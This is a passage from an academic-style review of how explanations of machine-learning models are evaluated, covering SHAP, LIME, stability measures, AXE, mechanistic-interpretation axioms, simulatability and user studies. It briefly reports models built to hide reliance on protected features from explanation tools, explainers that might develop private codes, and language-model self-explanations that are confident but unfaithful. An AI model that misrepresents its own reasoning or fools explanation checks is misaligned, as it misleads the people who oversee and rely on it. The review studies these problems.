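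Exact Shapley values can fail these tests too. Ann's exam result has the largest absolute score although it is irrelevant to her rejection. They can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a model outputs 2a + b, both features average zero, and the input is a = 1, b = 3. The Shapley scores are 2 for a and 3 for b, but shifting a changes the output twice as much as shifting b by the same amount. These scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms but fail the first and last requirements in the table.

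The gradient would pass both tests on this model, because the tests measure the effect of a change, not a contribution. LIME's coefficients are closer to gradients than SHAP scores are, which may be one reason LIME did better on the last requirement for houses. The failures still matter to anyone who uses SHAP scores to predict what a change would do, which Bilodeau and colleagues warned against on the basis of their theorem.

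SHAP also gave two models different top features for 10% to 12% of the pairs, while LIME did so for 3% on houses and almost none on wines. When SHAP's top features differed, the models' sensitivities matched the difference about as rarely as they would with random scores. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many of SHAP's differences come from the explanation method. LIME's agreement could mean that one feature really dominates or that LIME hides differences between the models, and their data don't show which. They also warn that shifted inputs may be unrealistic and that the results depend on the size of the shift. They treat a violation as a reason to investigate further.

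### Stability as a requirement

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index based on four axioms. Explanations should change little under small amounts of noise, when a feature is nearly a copy of another, after minor updates to the model and after small shifts in the data. They measure the average distance Δ between the explanations before and after such a change, and define

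reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ).

A further component compares explanations at successive moments in a time series.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score for temporal reliability, and they test this. A constant explanation had a temporal reliability of 1 and no predictive value (R² of about 0). The gradient multiplied by the input had a temporal reliability of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

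A more serious problem with their results is that random scores drifted less over time than those from Integrated Gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT and permutation importance on all three time-series datasets (brain signals, physical activity and electricity demand). On electricity demand, the drift was 0.006 for random scores and at least 0.87 for each of the four methods. MCIR, which did best overall, has zero drift by construction. One drift reported for SHAP is −0.29, although drift is an average distance and cannot be negative. It would therefore be unwise to choose a method based on these rankings.

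The axiom about copies also depends on a debatable definition. Suppose a dataset gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a method splits the credit equally between the two. To compare this with a model that has a single temperature feature, Sengupta and colleagues drop the duplicate's score instead of adding it to the other score. The method then appears to have lost half the credit, although its two scores add up to the right total.

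In a review of interpretability research, Hase and Shen call it a mistake to require explanations to be stable under small changes to the input. If the model is sensitive to such changes, the explanation should show this. For example, our applicant and Ann differ in a single feature but need different explanations because the college admits one and denies the other. A more defensible axiom would require stable explanations only where the model's behaviour is stable.

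### Evaluation without altered inputs

Tests that delete the highest-scoring features are open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the altered inputs look unnatural. Retraining the model on such inputs avoids this problem, but the test then measures a different model, as Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for measuring the quality of feature scores. The measure should depend on the particular instance and on the particular model, but not on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Their measure, AXE, never alters an input. It takes the n highest-scoring features, finds the k cases in the dataset most similar in those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match the prediction being explained.

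Their case against the usual tests is partly mathematical. Many of them measure how well the scores predict the model's response to random alterations, and LIME computes its scores by minimising nearly the same error. The gradient does best when the alterations are very small, and SHAP does best when the test replaces features with their averages and weights the combinations appropriately. A ranking of methods may therefore mainly reflect the test designer's choice of alterations.

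Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on deliberately deceptive models. These base their decisions on a protected feature, such as sex or race, but are built so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless feature instead. A good measure should give higher scores to explanations that name the protected feature. AXE did so in all ten cases, while a test that alters the most important feature did so in seven and one that alters unimportant features did so in three.

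AXE's standard for a good explanation is close to label recovery, and it can give a good score to features that the model did not use. Consider a first-time applicant with work experience and low grades who failed the exam. The classifier denies five of the eight first-time applicants, so a majority vote among them gives the right label. If these eight people are the neighbours, first-time status passes AXE as the explanation, although only the exam result mattered. For the same reason, a feature that always matches sex would score as well as sex itself. Rawal and colleagues object to the other tests because one could build an explanation method that searches for the features with the best score, but one could do the same with AXE.

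### Finding the cause of a failure

Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. One possible reason, according to Hase and Shen, is that researchers often don't specify what they want to explain. It could be one trained model, all the models that a training procedure might produce, or the task itself, and each needs its own test.

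Once the question is clear, researchers can often isolate the cause of a failure. They can test whether approximation is the cause by running the exact method on a model small enough to allow it. If exact Shapley values pass a test that KernelSHAP fails, the sampling caused the failure. Ann's exact scores also fail, so more samples would not help her. Researchers can rule out unnatural inputs as the cause by restricting the test to plausible inputs or by looking for a counterexample in the data, like the toad.

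One can also train the model so that altered inputs are no longer unusual. Madsen and colleagues describe a version of the language model RoBERTa that learned during training to handle missing words. Inputs with deleted words then resemble its training data, and the test measures the model that people use. This training did not reduce the model's accuracy.

Testing a metric on scores that are known to be useless can reveal that the metric is faulty. Spieker and colleagues' comparison of scores with effects passes this test, because random scores have a correlation of zero, but Sengupta and colleagues' temporal measure fails it.

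Tests with different assumptions have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is also stronger evidence than either result alone. In Ann's case, changing her exam result does not change the decision, so a test based on altered inputs rejects the exam as the main reason for her denial. AXE rejects it too, because seven of the eight people who passed the exam were admitted. First-time status, lack of work experience and low grades each pass both tests.

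### Axioms for a network's internal steps

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) wrote axioms designed to be tested by sampling. The axioms apply to mechanistic interpretations, which describe the algorithm a whole network has learned rather than explain a single prediction. Such an interpretation is a program with the same number of steps as the network, but it operates on readable states, such as a list of conditions, instead of thousands of activations. A function α translates activations into readable states, and γ translates them back.

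Each of the four axioms must hold at every step for a share of at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

- Prefix equivalence: running the interpretation from the start through step i gives the state that α reads from the network after step i.
- Component equivalence: running only step i of the interpretation, from the state that α reads before that step, gives the state that α reads after it.
- Prefix replaceability: if the interpretation replaces the network's first i steps and γ translates the result back, the rest of the network produces the original output.
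- Component replaceability: the same holds when the interpretation replaces step i alone.

The admission network that first computes E and Q sets Q to 1 if F = 0 or W = 1 or G = 1. Someone who interprets Q as "has work experience or good grades", forgetting repeat applicants, gets Q wrong for two of the 16 applicants, those with F = 0, W = 0 and G = 0. One of the two failed the exam and is denied either way, so a test of the output alone would find only the other error.

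The prefix axioms are needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for up to 10% of inputs, the component axioms alone give no guarantee about the whole chain.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause requires at least one of two literals to hold. The network is right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the first layer turns the text into a list of clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments of true and false, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

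The clause list matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas when the order of the two literals in a clause was ignored. This gives an upper bound on ε of 0.0000374 with 95% confidence. But replacing the first layer with the interpretation changed the final answer for about 4.2% of formulas. The network's activations contain information that the clause list omits, which γ fills in with averages.

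They compared two interpretations of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron becomes active if any assignment from a fixed set makes the formula true. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron. The bound on the error in predicting the neurons' states was 30.9% for the simpler interpretation and 18.2% for the trees. But when each interpretation replaced the network up to that point, the bound on the share of changed answers was 0.29% for the simpler interpretation and 1.28% for the trees. Someone who tested only the final answers would therefore choose the interpretation that describes the neurons less accurately.

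These results also depend on the researchers' choices. They count a neuron as active if its value exceeds 0.5, but γ sets active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the bounds on changed answers rise to 13.5% and 24.9%. A low ε therefore depends on both the interpretation and its translation functions.

The definition of equality matters just as much. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an existing interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113, in which the intermediate values are continuous. When they counted two values as equal if both had the same effect on the later steps, the interpretation matched perfectly, with a bound of 0.000335. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place and compared them, ε was 1. They acknowledge a trade-off, since the first definition ignores differences that never affect the answer but makes the test less able to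 confirm what happens inside the network.

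## Whether the axioms capture what people can understand and use

A formula that takes up megabytes, like some that Kolárik and colleagues compute, can guarantee a network's prediction without helping anyone understand it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that the problem is general, because researchers justify explanation methods by mathematical properties that often come from their own intuitions, without knowing whether readers need those properties.

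1. An explanation is good only if the person who receives it understands it.
2. Whether someone understands it depends on what that person knows, assumes and wants.
3. The axioms mention only the model, its inputs and the explanation.

Satisfying the axioms is not enough to ensure that people understand an explanation, because understanding differs between readers and whether a function satisfies the axioms does not depend on the reader.

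People who check explanations with software can reject the premise that a person must understand them. An auditor, for example, may only want a verifier to confirm that a 500-pixel reason guarantees the label. But this does not help a rejected applicant, who needs to understand the reason. The premise that understanding depends on the reader is harder to reject, but anyone who equates simplicity with a small number of literals implicitly rejects it, because that number is the same for every reader.

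The formal statements of the axioms refer only to the features, the classes, the classifier and the instance, but the thinking behind them also considers users. Amgoud and Cooper exclude empty explanations because these are uninformative, and they introduce Novelty so that users can learn what to change.

### Limiting the size of explanations

The simplest way to take the reader into account is to restrict the explanation space. Wolf and colleagues left understandability out of theirs, while Amgoud and Ben-Naim chose sets of literals because people find them easy to interpret. One could also limit the number of literals, but a fixed limit conflicts with other axioms. For example, every sufficient reason for approval by the committee of 21 contains at least 11 votes. A function limited to seven literals must either return nothing, which violates Success, or return a reason that does not guarantee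 the decision.

Size is also only a rough measure of an explanation's difficulty. Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the mental effort an explanation demands, but they found that researchers' formulas for it all measure some form of size.

### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

In *The Explanation Game* (not the 2025 paper of that title on Shapley values), David Watson and Luciano Floridi include the person who receives the explanation in their mathematical model. One player, Alice, wants to know why a model f made a certain prediction, and another, Bob, helps her. Alice first states which other outcome she expected or wanted, and in what terms she wants the explanation. For a handwritten digit, she may prefer curves and edges to pixels. She also states what she could do with the answer and how much she values the possible results.

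Bob queries f as often as he likes and trains a simpler model g on the answers. Alice asks him what g would output if particular features changed, and from his replies she builds her own model h of g. Three quantities then measure the explanation:

- accuracy, which is high if g makes few errors about f
- simplicity, which is high if h makes few errors about g
- relevance, which is the expected value to Alice of her best action, given what she now believes

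Bob could give Alice the complete formula of a network with a hundred layers, which would be perfectly accurate, but she could not predict anything from it. Watson and Floridi doubt that simplicity means anything without a particular reader in mind, so they measure it by Alice's errors. An explanation is optimal if no other is better in one respect without being worse in another. Alice can choose among the optimal explanations, which form a surface called the Pareto frontier.

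They introduce relevance with the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. Alice, who is black and poor, asks why it refused her. "Because you are not wealthy" and "because you are not white" are equally simple, and each is wrong about a quarter of applicants if all four combinations of race and wealth are equally common. But only race would give Alice grounds to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she gives 90% probability to whichever cause the bank names, suing has an expected value of −0.4 when the bank names wealth, so she does nothing, and 4.4 when it names race, so she sues.

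The logical axioms solve part of this problem. "Not wealthy" is not a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the bank lends to poor white applicants. The only minimal sufficient reason is "not wealthy and not white", which reveals the role of race. A counterfactual, however, can leave race out. "If you had been wealthy, we would have lent you the money" satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity, and these axioms do not require the bank to mention that being white would also have changed the decision.

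The measure of relevance uses Alice's beliefs after the explanation, so an answer that wrongly convinces her that she would win a lawsuit counts as highly relevant. Accuracy does not prevent this in the example, because the two answers score equally on it.

Watson and Floridi anticipate the objection that no real person has such well-defined beliefs and preferences. They reply that idealisations are common in science, and that a group of people with software can take Alice's role. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that anyone can calculate which explanation is better once Alice's inputs are fixed. Explanations in different terms, such as pixels and curves, may still be impossible to compare.

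### Replacing the decoder with a person

Wolf and colleagues' label recovery allows any decoder, however complicated, so an encrypted copy of the input passes. Requiring the decoder to be a person rules out the encrypted copy, but "You were admitted" still passes because it states the label. Researchers therefore either keep the label out of the explanation or ask people to predict the model's output on a different input. They call the resulting property simulatability, meaning how well someone can predict the model's output with the help of the explanation.

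*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example with a language model. Asked whether dolphins swim, the model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The reader should then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the test as two predictions about a new input x′:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′) and ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′).

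The predictor P knows the original input x and the model's answer y both times, but sees the explanation e only the second time. Merely repeating the answer therefore gains nothing. If A₁ and A₂ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, then Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the normalised simulatability gain as

(A₂ − A₁) / (1 − A₁).

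A gain of 1 means that the explanation removed all errors, and a negative gain means that it misled the predictor.

Suppose a friend of our admitted applicant has to predict the decisions on the ten possible applicants who differ from the admitted applicant in one or two features. The classifier admits five of the ten, so always predicting the same decision would be right five times. Given the reason {E = 1, W = 1}, the friend might predict Admit for everyone it fits and Deny for everyone else. These predictions are right eight times, a gain of 0.6. With {E = 1}, the same strategy is right nine times, a gain of 0.8.

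The friend therefore predicts better with the set that does not guarantee admission than with the one that does. The friend treats each reason as the whole rule, although a sufficient reason implies nothing about people it does not fit. This mistake causes fewer errors with {E = 1}, which gives the wrong prediction only for Ann. Simulatability therefore depends on the reader's habits as well as the explanation.

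One can also choose explanations by their effect on a listener, as the essay *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* proposes. By Bayes' theorem,

P(y | x, e) = P(y | x) · P(e | x, y) / P(e | x).

If the explanation is equally likely whatever the label is, the fraction equals 1 and the listener learns nothing. An explainer that maximises the listener's accuracy could learn to signal the label. One version in the essay trains the listener on human explanations, then freezes it and keeps new explanations close to human ones. This prevents the explainer and listener from developing a private code, but the explainer could still exploit cues the listener already responds to.

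### What readers infer

Jacovi and colleagues derive their requirements from an explanation's effect on the reader. In their view, an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with a coherent mental model, meaning beliefs about the AI that its further behaviour doesn't contradict. This differs from the Coherence axiom, which compares explanations with each other. Our applicant may conclude from {E = 1, W = 1} that the college requires work experience, and then meet someone it admitted for good grades. The explanation was correct and satisfies the axiom, but this admission contradicts the applicant's mental model.

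Jacovi and colleagues trace such failures to gaps that readers fill by guessing. If an explanation highlights a phrase in the positive review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", readers do not know whether the model would respond the same way to "Best Indian" or "Best fish". If an explanation cites whiskers as the reason a model classified a cat as a carnivore, readers will assume that the model detected the whiskers in the picture, when it may have mistaken long blades of grass for them. To fill the gaps, an explanation should cover which parts of the input mattered, how the model represented them, and what change would have altered the outcome. Readers should also be able to test their guesses on more cases and correct them.

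On this account, correctness is useful but not necessary. The standard depends heavily on how many cases the reader sees. A bank customer who sees only one decision will never find a contradiction, so almost any explanation of it counts as a success. Jacovi and colleagues accept that someone has to decide how long the search for contradictions must last, and they leave this to society or regulators.

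Subhash and colleagues give the reader's task a similar role in their survey, but they still define properties with formulas. Heart patients and loan applicants who want to know what to change need a short list on which every item works, which in terms of the axioms is some form of validity. A scientist looking for unknown protein interactions can weed out false leads but may never notice an omission, and so needs something closer to Exhaustivity. They conclude that the right formula for a property depends on the task.

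Whether explanations should be robust also depends on how readers use them. Subhash and colleagues value explanations that change little between similar inputs, because users assume that an explanation also applies to cases that look the same to them. Hase and Shen reject this requirement and think it probably confuses plausibility (how convincing an explanation is) with faithfulness (how accurately it describes the model). Users do make that assumption, but an explanation helps them more if it states which cases it covers. For example, {E = 1, W = 1} shows that the reason for admitting our applicant does not apply to Ann, who has no work experience.

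### Experiments with people

Early experiments on how well people predict a model's output gave mixed results. People did better with rules such as those from Anchors in some experiments, and with weights such as those from LIME in others. According to a review by Baer and colleagues, studies that compared heat maps found no clear link between automatic correctness scores and people's performance. Most of these studies used photographs, in which people can often recognise the object without help.

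Baer and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people, using artificial curves with no real-world meaning. Each curve was a random walk with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B), and a heat map highlighted the peak or valley. Participants needed both the map and the curve, since the map did not reveal the class. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. The researchers shifted the highlighted region for three of the four groups.

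| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect maps, many people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing while others did very well, so a correct explanation was not enough for everyone. With an overlap of 70% or less, nobody scored above 75%. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern, which suggests that simulatability is not the whole of understanding. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their own accuracy only in the group with perfect maps. The researchers set the rule themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew exactly how correct each map was.

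Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two forms of explanation in a study of 340 people. A small neural network used six features to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. One group saw a decision tree that approximated the network, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw both.

For mushrooms, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in view, compared with 65.6% for people with the weights in view. When the tree was removed, that group's accuracy fell to 63.9%. For wines, the weights were easier to remember. People who had learned from the weights were right 72.3% of the time without seeing them, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned from the tree. Making the explanations more complex made no significant difference within the range tested, which is another reason not to equate size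 with difficulty.

People found it harder to change the network's answer by altering one feature. On the wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The explanations were probably part of the difficulty, since crossing a threshold in an approximate tree may not change the network's answer. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and never took part, so the general public may do worse than these results suggest.

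Evidence is also mixed on whether explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes. In some of the studies that Baer and colleagues review, explanations made people rely on the AI more whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced this overreliance. In one experiment where people identified birds with AI support, incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially non-experts.

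### Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can explain its label in ordinary sentences that anyone can read, but the explanation may not be true of the model. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), such self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and the usual tests of faithfulness do not suit them. The same model can give different answers and explanations when the question is repeated, and asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. There may therefore be no single explanation function to which an axiom could apply.

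Simulatability still offers a way to test them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Accuracy rose by only about two percentage points from 61.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help, but a gain this small on 700 questions could be due to chance. The increase in confidence is clearer, and it is worrying because the explanations may not have made people's predictions more accurate.

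The explanations helped most when they included a criterion that people could apply to the follow-up question. They could also mislead people. One participant inferred from the model's comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

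In a much larger study, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with five language models as the predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were real records that differed in at most two features. Every model's self-explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%.

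For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

To test whether the models drew on knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5, the gain was 30.2% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements. The difference was consistent across all five model families, which suggests the models have some self-knowledge. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply.

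*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such benefit when models explained mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help five simulators predict the effects of changing the prompt. After the models were trained to do so, their explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

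Every study except Hong and Roth's used language models as readers in place of people, and the models are doubtful substitutes. Hong and Roth's model judge made the same yes/no prediction as the human only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. In their wider tests, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model judge and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with the two-point gain for people.

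### Axioms as necessary conditions

Defenders of axioms can fully accept the argument from the receiver, because it only denies that axioms are sufficient. Amgoud and Cooper make the more modest claim that axioms state precisely what people want from an explanation and show explicitly how types of explanation differ. Meeting a formal criterion can also be necessary for a particular use.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose one such condition, that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome in the world. Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age may wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. LIME, Integrated Gradients and common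 versions of SHAP can all give nonzero scores to features like age in this example.

Haufe and colleagues' condition conflicts with Sensitivity, an established axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues. In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, the outcome is Y, the features are X₂, which is independent of Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂, and the best model computes X₁ + X₂. Under their condition, X₂ must not be treated as important. Under Sensitivity, X₂ must get a nonzero score whenever the input differs from the baseline only in that feature, because the model's output then differs too. Stating both requirements formally shows that "important" had been covering two different purposes. Someone debugging the model needs to know that it uses X₂, while someone looking for causes of a disease needs to know that X₂ alone does not predict it.

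Haufe and colleagues agree with the critics that axioms such as Sensitivity are sanity checks and do not define a correct or useful explanation. They want researchers to state what an explanation will be used for and derive a criterion of correctness from that use. The formal problem would then include the reader's aims, but not what the reader knows or is likely to misread.

Whether an axiom is necessary depends on how the explanation will be used. The friend who wants to predict as many admissions as possible does better with {E = 1}, even though it doesn't guarantee admission, than with the sufficient reason {E = 1, W = 1}. An applicant deciding whether to rely on the exam alone needs an explanation that does guarantee it, because Ann passed the exam and the college still turned her down.
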